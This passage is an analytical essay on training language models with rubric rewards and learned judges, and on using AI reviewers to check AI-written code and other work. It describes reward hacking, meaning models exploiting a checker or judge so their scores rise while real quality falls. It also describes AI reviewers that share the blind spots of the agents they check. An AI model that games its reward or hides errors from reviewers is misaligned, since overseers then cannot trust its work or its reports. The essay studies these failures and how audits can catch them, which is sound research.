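Answer A is informative but includes advice to wait a week, which could kill the patient. Answer B is short and includes advice to go to hospital. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour B.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this kind of trade by setting the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. Answer A would then score zero and B would keep its 0.74. But if whoever wrote the rubric had also classed stopping ibuprofen as essential, B would score zero too. The reward therefore depends on somebody's medical judgment about which criteria are essential, even though a machine does the marking.

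A graded reward, such as a rubric score, can rank failed attempts, while a pass-or-fail checker scores them all the same. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, all eight fail in 43% of groups, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to rewrite search queries. With a reward that combined a rubric and a graded score for the search results, 44% of groups contained different rewards, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. A learned verifier can therefore do better on Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, while doing worse on his fourth, low noise.

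### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, mostly working from a reference answer. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. Both models earned a reward when the judge picked the answer marked as better in a set of recorded preferences.

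In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without using a stronger model or new data. A copy of the original model, kept unchanged during training, judged the new answers by comparing them in pairs. The researchers wrote the rubric by hand and introduced its criteria one at a time.

| Work | Model trained | Judge in training | Task | Main result | How they measured it |
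|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Medical advice | Up to 31% better than training on a judge's 1–10 score | Same judge, with doctors' rubrics |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Instructions and general chat | Average score rose from 46.8 to 55.4 | Standard benchmarks |
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Copy of the original model | Short fiction | Preferred to the original model 70.5% of the time | Three professional annotators |
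| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Copy of the original model | Medical advice | Score 14.6% above the original model's | Benchmark rubrics |
| Bansal and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Unchanged language model | Search queries | Up to 6% better at finding the answer in the top three results | Search results |

Human experts confirmed only the fiction result. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Their judgments support the training as a whole, but don't show that introducing criteria gradually works better than using a fixed rubric. For that claim, Motwani and colleagues rely on AI judges, whose estimates of the improvement varied. The trained model beat the original in 59% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it a slightly lower rubric score than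 the original.

Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so a model that had learned to write answers the judge scored highly would also have done well on the test, whether or not they were better. This is less likely to explain the whole gain because physicians wrote the test rubrics, and models trained on science rubrics also improved on a multiple-choice science exam, which has definite answers. On that exam, they gained at most 7% over models trained on 1–10 scores.

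In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on 1,000 medical conversations.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

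Training against any of the judges produced a better model than imitation did. This counts against the simplest form of premise 4, that developers without a checker can do little except collect human examples. But showing the judge a reference answer added almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four more. Much of the benefit came from having a good answer to compare with, which nobody has for the Brazilian strategy.

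Part of the gain Xu and colleagues report comes from longer answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests, their model's win rate rose from 33.5% to 56.2%, but after a correction for length it rose only from 36.2% to 44.8%. On IFEval, where programs check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, the strict score rose from 72.5% to 76.2%.

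### Recognising a better answer

Many readers can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. A model that is also better at judging answers than writing them can help to train itself. Motwani and colleagues say that a model has a generation-verification gap if the answers it picks from N attempts are better, on average, than the answers it gives in one attempt.

In the simplest case, the model writes two answers, each with a chance p of being good. If exactly one is good, the judge picks it with probability a. Picking raises the chance of a good answer by

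2p(1 − p)(a − ½).

With p = 30% and a = 75%, the chance rises from 30% to 40.5%. A judge that guesses (a = 50%) leaves the chance at 30%, and one that is usually wrong lowers it. The quantity a − ½ therefore has the same role here as t − f had for an automatic checker. A judge that couldn't have written the answer can still help if it is right more often than not.

Some judges are only a little better than guessing. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained picked the preferred piece 63.2% of the time on a benchmark of creative writing, a kind of text it wasn't trained on. In the example, that accuracy would raise the chance of a good answer from 30% to about 35.5%. Training repeats the selection many times, so a small advantage can add up if the judge stays accurate as the answers change.

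Motwani and colleagues found that when a model picked from its own attempts at a short story, GPT-5.2 preferred the pick to the model's ordinary stories more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the bigger of two models. Their training also helped bigger models more. The trained model beat the original 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the largest commercial models would benefit most, although GPT-5.2, as the judge, may share some of the smaller models' tastes.

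*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning to judge answers also teaches a model to produce them. The researchers trained two versions of each of three small models on mathematics problems, rewarding one for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They then measured how well each version solved problems and judged another model's solutions.

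| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge | Change in judging accuracy: trained to solve | Change in judging accuracy: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | +0.4 points | +16.7 points |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | −4.6 points | +5.9 points |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | +4.4 points | +5.0 points |

Models trained only on judging solved about as many problems as those trained on solving. Training on solving improved judging little, except in the largest model. The largest model trained on judging also used only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. For all three models, alternating between the two kinds of training beat training on solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

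This is encouraging for judgment-heavy work, because experts can often grade more answers than they could write. But the models learned which of their judgments were right from an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to judge without one. An expert's grades for market strategies would be much noisier than that answer key.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, falls between exact and learned checking. A proof assistant can check only proofs in a formal language, while most mathematicians write theirs in ordinary prose. DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in prose proofs and grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, starting from grades by human experts. A second check tested whether the faults it named were real, since a grader could otherwise reach the right grade by inventing an error. DeepSeek then used the grader to reward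 a model for writing proofs. Unlike a proof assistant applied to a correct formal statement, the grader can be wrong. But mathematicians largely agree on what a valid proof is, while directors have no similar agreement about strategies.

### Learning to please the judge

A judge that is right 75% of the time on a model's first answers may do much worse on later ones, because training moves the answers towards whatever the judge rewards. The models that learned to write "python" in their arithmetic answers were exploiting a fault planted in an exact checker, whereas a learned verifier has faults that nobody planted or listed.

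Motwani and colleagues measured the effect in fiction by training a model against a fixed rubric. Its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate over the original model did not consistently improve. They also trained models for 200 steps on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising, while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Models trained on the fixed rubric repeated phrases more often, and some of their stories contained stray words in other languages. Motwani and colleagues cite 2023 research by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that found the same pattern with preference models, whose scores kept rising as the true quality of the answers declined.

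These curves are the best evidence for premise 4. In the experiments described earlier, training on mathematics with an exact checker was still producing steady gains at step 350. Training against a fixed rubric typically levels off within a few hundred steps, so a developer may gain little from more computing power. But the limit depends on the method, since Motwani and colleagues' model continued to improve past step 1,000 with their changing rubric.

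Their method changes the target before the model can exploit it too thoroughly. Every 100 steps they add a criterion, which gets half the total weight, and the older criteria split the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for one half and each of the others for one eighth.

Comparing answers in pairs also helps. When a judge gives every story 9 out of 10, the advantages are all zero and learning stops, but it can still pick the better of two excellent stories. This takes many comparisons, because eight stories form 28 pairs and the judge has to compare each pair on every criterion. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method from an earlier project, Writing-Zero, that picks one answer in the group at random and compares the others with it, which reduces the 28 pairs to seven.

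Jia and colleagues' own system writes new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how the two differ. The judge scores the difference on each criterion from −2 to 2, and the final score is a weighted average calculated outside the judge. A model has less opportunity to learn the weaknesses of a particular list of criteria, because the list keeps changing. Programs separately check anything that has an exact answer, such as length or format.

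Yu and colleagues take this division of labour further in questions about images. For example, if an answer should state the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct time, because it might then report that time even when the answer doesn't contain it. A judge marks only the criteria that no program can check.

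Over 15 benchmarks, this method, which uses a partly learned signal, beat ordinary RLVR, which uses an exact one, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Such direct comparisons are rare. But the tasks already had checkable answers, so the result shows that a judge can add to exact checks, not that it can replace them. A stricter test of premise 4 would use programming tasks, train one model against a rubric with the tests hidden and another against the tests, and compare the two.

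Experts can also check the judge. Before training, Bansal and colleagues had specialists grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a rubric and compared the judge's marks with held-back specialist grades. This can expose a bad rubric at the start, but not a weakness that the model starts exploiting at step 300. Developers could repeat the comparison during training. For medical advice, grading fifty answers at ten minutes each would take an expert about a day, but grading fifty forty-page strategies would take too long to be practical.

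### Turning professional work into checkable tasks

Developers can look for parts of professional work that have definite answers, rather than build a better judge. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically with company filings, court records and other public documents. Its system starts with the answer and writes the question last.

1. An AI agent finds a conclusion that the documents support and writes an analysis based on exact quotations.
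2. A program confirms that every quotation appears in the documents and recalculates every figure.
3. A second agent gets the same evidence without the conclusion and tries to derive it.
4. A third agent compares the two analyses, and the system repairs the task or repeats the derivation if they differ.
5. Another agent writes a question, along with a list of facts that a correct answer must contain and mistakes that make it fail.

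One task concerns SouthState, an American bank whose reserve for bad loans rose by 33% in six months. The model has to work out whether this means the bank's loans had become riskier. The filings show that total lending grew by 39% over the same period, so the reserve fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans, and the rise isn't evidence that the loans had become riskier. All six models the researchers tested reached this conclusion. Three of them also blamed the bank's acquisitions, which the filings don't establish and which counts as a fatal mistake under the scoring list.

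The system turned 96,524 financial documents into 1,000 tasks. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of them and found that 174 needed no substantial correction. Most of the problems in the other 12 involved unfair scoring. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts at 400 tasks. After training, it fully solved 16 of 75 new tasks, up from 5. Its score on the public questions of a separate finance benchmark also rose from 29.6% to 51.9%, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of the generated tasks. Chen, Lyu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on these tasks to future work.

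An AI judge still marks the answers, but its task is much narrower than judging quality in general. Across 60 answers, it agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of individual items. An average task has about 12 required facts, and an answer passes only if it gets everything right. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about a third of the answers would contain at least one disputed item, so the verdict on a whole answer is less reliable than the 96.7% figure suggests.

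This approach leaves out any question that the documents can't settle. The system could generate a question about how two retailers' profits in Brazil changed after accounting for exchange rates, but not one about whether a third company should enter the market. The approach also removes the work of deciding what to ask. When the researchers wrote 20 questions first and then looked for the answers, five attempts produced no answer that even appeared to pass verification. A director has to start from the question and may have to decide without the evidence she wants.

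Simulators and formal rules have similar drawbacks. A developer could simulate the Brazilian market and reward strategies for their simulated sales. The scores would be quick and repeatable, but a model would learn to succeed with the customers and competitors the simulator's author imagined, much as a robot trained in simulation can learn to walk on a floor with the wrong friction. Formal rules suit work that is already precise. A program could check whether the repayments in a loan agreement add up, but not whether the borrower would be wise to sign it.

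### Long projects and late outcomes

Most of these experiments train models on short pieces of work, such as a reply to a patient, a story or a search query. The finance tasks require more searching, but their answers exist before the model begins. Motwani and colleagues explain that longer open-ended projects are harder because a single score at the end covers many decisions and doesn't show which of them helped. They propose training in stages, with separate criteria for the sources a model gathers, its synthesis of them and the final report. They haven't tested this, although they note that other developers already use rubrics to train research agents.

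Scoring by stages would identify a model's mistakes earlier, as the rubric defines them, but would not test whether the rubric is right. Experts might reward a market strategy for a cautious sales forecast and a plan for a fall in the currency, but only later sales can show whether strategies with those features do better. None of these experiments compares a judge's scores with outcomes years later.

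Researchers could make that comparison with old strategies whose results are known, provided the judge hadn't already read about them in its training data. Because luck also affects results, a small sample would be unreliable. Suppose 60% of the strategies the judge rated highly had succeeded, compared with 40% of the rest. A sample of 40, split evenly between the two groups, would show about 12 successes against 8, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 200 strategies the difference would probably be clear, and the researchers could begin to see which criteria had predicted success.

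## AI reviewers of finished work

A judge too weak to train a model may still help someone decide whether to use a model's work. Training gives the model thousands of chances to exploit whatever the judge overlooks, while a reviewer of finished work may see each piece only once. If AI reviewers are accurate enough, a company could delegate work that its staff doesn't have time to check in full. People could then delegate work that requires a lot of judgment sooner, even if premise 4 remained true of training.

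Companies can arrange AI review in several ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent re-examines its own work | Further passes by the same model | It may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error |
| Second model | A different model examines the work | One pass, plus time spent on false alarms | It may have learned the same mistakes |
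| Panel | Several models vote, or any of them can object | One pass per member | Their agreement may come from a shared mistake |
| Reviewer that runs tests | The reviewer writes and runs its own checks | Computing time and a safe place to run the work | Nobody can run a market strategy |
| Triage | The reviewer settles clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a person | Human time for the doubtful cases | A confident mistake never reaches the person |

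### When author and reviewer share blind spots

Suppose 10% of an agent's repairs are wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of all repairs are wrong and unnoticed. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same errors as the agent and misses 60% of the wrong repairs, that share rises to 6%.

Reviewers also reject some good work, and a person has to sort out these false alarms. The table assumes 1,000 repairs, false alarms on 10% of the good ones, and 15 minutes of a programmer's time for each flagged repair.

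| | Reviewer misses one fifth of errors | Reviewer misses three fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong repairs flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Good repairs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Programmer's time | 42.5 hours | 32.5 hours |
| Wrong repairs that pass | 20 | 60 |

Checking every repair by hand would take 250 hours, so both reviewers save most of that time. The worse reviewer seems to save more because it flags fewer repairs (130). But the better reviewer would flag nearly as few (135) if only 5% of the repairs were wrong. The company therefore can't tell from the number of flags alone whether it has a good agent or a reviewer that overlooks the agent's mistakes.

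Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of the errors, independently of each other, 0.4% of all repairs will contain errors that neither catches. If the second instead misses three fifths of the errors that got past the first, this rises to 1.2%. If their false alarms are also independent, adding the second reviewer raises the number of good repairs flagged from 90 to 171.

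### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of answers from 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

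Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Using a reviewer from a different company may therefore help less as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the others, treating the judge's own answers as correct. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. For the same reason, a cheap reviewer of an expensive agent's work may raise many false alarms.

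These percentages don't measure how often an AI reviewer would miss an error. They leave out how often both models are wrong, and a reviewer may notice a flaw in a finished argument even if it would have made the same mistake itself. Bad questions can also make models seem to share mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, including one where they all gave the same answer, and attributed some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

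Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that relies more on judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one careless human rating would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

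*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The paper attributes the panel's poor result to these shared errors, but weaker members could also have outvoted the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

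### Asking an agent to attack its own work

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-review on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. After an agent submitted a repair, they told it to act as a hostile reviewer: "Assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise." The agent then had up to three rounds to read the code, run tests and revise the repair, without seeing whether it had passed the benchmark.

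| Procedure | Tasks solved | Steps taken by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,332 |
| One attempt with hostile self-review | 184 | 189,371 |
| Independent retries | 221 | 130,564 |
| Search guided by before-and-after tests | 264 | 132,697 |

Self-review took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer tasks. That difference is too small to show that self-review did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Between 78% and 85% of the review rounds changed no code. Starting again from scratch worked better than self-review and took fewer steps.

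The most successful procedure tried repairs in different places and by different methods, and judged each attempt by running code. The agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then ran it with and without the repair. If the test passed both times, the attempt earned no credit. When Mohsin and colleagues stopped running the test without the repair, the number of solved tasks fell from 264 to 237. The agent wrote the test in both cases, so much of the benefit came from checking whether the test could detect a missing repair.

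These results come from one model with 30 billion parameters, and a stronger model might review itself better. Training can also improve a reviewer. Mohsin and colleagues replaced the model that checked repairs with a trained version and left the model that wrote them unchanged. On 270 tasks kept out of training, the share solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

### AI code review in use

OpenAI published CriticGPT, a model for criticising code, in June 2024. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say it shaped OpenAI's later reviewer but was designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for everyday use. Most early systems were given only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run code, which in the company's tests helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false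 alarms.

OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose missing a real bug would waste two hours later, reading a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A reviewer of medical prescriptions should comment even when the chance of being right is much lower, because a missed overdose does far more harm than a wasted half hour.

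Companies publish favourable figures about their own AI reviewers. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its tool. Neither figure measures the share of bugs that the reviewers caught.

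Independent researchers have found that programmers act on far fewer AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covered 16 tools, most of them probably simpler than today's agents. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a result from the company Beko, where people marked most automated comments as resolved, but warns that closing a comment doesn't prove that anybody fixed the fault.

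| Source | What counts as success | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI's own figure) | Programmer changed the code | 52.7% | not given |
| Beko's deployment | Comment marked as resolved | 73.8% | not given |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (one tool) | Code changed after the comment | 2.6% | 84.8% |

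The definitions differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the tools. A reviewer whose suggestions are rarely adopted can still be useful. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, AI reviewers made 88,011 code suggestions and people made 25,673. At the reported rates, projects adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Somebody had to ignore or reject the other 73,000 or so from AI, compared with about 11,000 from people.

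Zhong and colleagues also sampled 383 AI suggestions that programmers had answered but not adopted. In 28.7% of them the suggested code was wrong, and in 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem another way, so the suggestion may still have been useful. The sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered, which may have been worse or may just have gone unread.

The share of real defects that a reviewer catches is much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the defects. OpenAI tested its reviewer on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with little computing power. But this test can't reveal the kinds of bugs that both reviewers miss, because it includes only bugs that the earlier one found.

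The reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in code by OpenAI's agent, Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Shared blind spots could explain this, or the agent's remaining bugs may have been harder to find. Self-review is also common outside OpenAI. Zhong and colleagues found that the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code openly written by an agent.

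### Whether people spend less time reviewing

An AI reviewer saves human time only if people can skip or shorten their own review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an early setback with an AI system at Meta that wrote code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these changes, because they had more code to read. Review times recovered after Meta hid the changes from reviewers by default and left the fixes to the code's author.

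*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI-written code disagree even on whether review effort goes up or down, although many use the same dataset. Their results depend on which agents and projects they include.

People may also save time by reviewing less carefully. At the software company described earlier, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell sharply as AI reviews spread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human comments per thousand lines also fell in open-source AI projects, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of errors and the person it replaces caught 70%, the company saves time but misses more errors.

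OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a project in which agents do almost all of the pull request reviewing and human review is optional. Anthropic's AI reviewer comments on code, but a person decides whether to approve it.

### Auditing the reviewer

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their model, the cost of checking a task is the lower of a person's cost and a machine's. The machine's cost falls as computing power grows, so more tasks seem affordable to check. But if the checker and the agent it checks fail in the same ways, hidden errors can increase while the share of work that counts as verified stays the same.

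Whether this happens depends on how many errors the reviewer misses. A company can measure this by giving the reviewer work with known errors and counting how many it misses.

A poor audit would add to the false confidence. Mohsin and colleagues' trained reviewer rejected 91% of wrong repairs containing the kinds of planted error it had trained on, but only 74% of those that other AI systems had produced naturally. A company that tested it with familiar planted errors would expect it to miss 9% of wrong repairs, but it would miss 26% of the natural ones. The known errors in an audit should therefore include natural mistakes by the agent the company uses.

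People find some natural mistakes only because a reviewer flagged them, so the audit also needs a random sample of work that the reviewer passed. In the earlier example, 2.4% of the repairs that the better reviewer passed were wrong, compared with 6.9% for the worse one. A thorough check of 200 passed repairs would therefore find about 5 errors for the better reviewer and 14 for the worse. At 15 minutes per repair, the check would take 50 hours, so the company would probably do it occasionally rather than for every batch. The checkers should not see the reviewer's verdicts, and should use evidence the reviewer lacked, such as customers' complaints.

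The audit must also include good work, especially good work done in an unusual way, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every error. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their AI reviewer of research papers was doing this. The audit must count serious errors separately, since an AI that reviews prescriptions could catch hundreds of spelling mistakes and miss a tenfold overdose. The company has to repeat the audit when it changes either the agent or the reviewer, because the two may no longer fail in the same places.

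In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) combine triage with a continuous audit. Their system chooses one of several cheap AI reviewers to score each answer. It accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive "oracle" that always gives the right verdict. To audit its decisions, it also sends the oracle a small random share of the answers it has accepted or rejected.

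If an accepted answer turns out to be wrong, the system raises the upper threshold. When it sends only 5% of accepted answers to the oracle, it counts each error found 20 times to account for errors in the answers it didn't check. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, the system was more accurate and cost less than any single reviewer. A company would usually have to use a human expert as its oracle, and experts also make mistakes.

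There may be no reliable test of the Brazilian strategy until the sales figures arrive. An AI reviewer could still check the tax rates and arithmetic, which would save the directors time. In the earlier calculation, delegating the strategy took the equivalent of 415 hours and doing it by hand took 380. Cutting the directors' checking from 32 hours to 8 would lower the total for delegating to 391, still more than doing it by hand. If the AI reviewer also raised the share of bad strategies caught from 40% to 50%, the total would fall to 336, and delegating would be the better choice.

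The directors might believe they had reached 336 when they were still at 391. The reviewer's comments could be detailed and correct about the tax rates without catching any more bad strategies. An audit of old strategies could reveal this, but the company would need many whose results were known.

### Who answers for a missed error

An AI reviewer can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so a person or company has to be responsible for the errors it misses. This could be the person who approves the work. For example, a lawyer who signs a court filing is still responsible for its citations even if an AI has checked them, which gives the lawyer a reason to look them up. But this arrangement works badly when the approver receives more work than anyone could examine.

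Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. An employer that gives one programmer 100 repairs a day to approve has effectively decided to rely on the AI reviewer, whatever the approval record shows. It would be fairer for the employer to bear the loss, since it chose the workload and gained from the savings. Bearing the loss would also give the employer a reason to pay for the audit.

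Catalini and colleagues expect some AI companies to sell work with a promise to pay if it fails. The price of that promise depends on how often the reviewer misses errors. If each unnoticed error costs $1,000, the seller must charge at least $20 per repair when 2% of repairs are wrong and unnoticed, and at least $60 when 6% are. The seller also needs enough money to cover many failures at once. If thousands of customers rely on the same AI reviewer, one blind spot could let the same error through for all of them, and the seller couldn't count on good results elsewhere to cover the claims.
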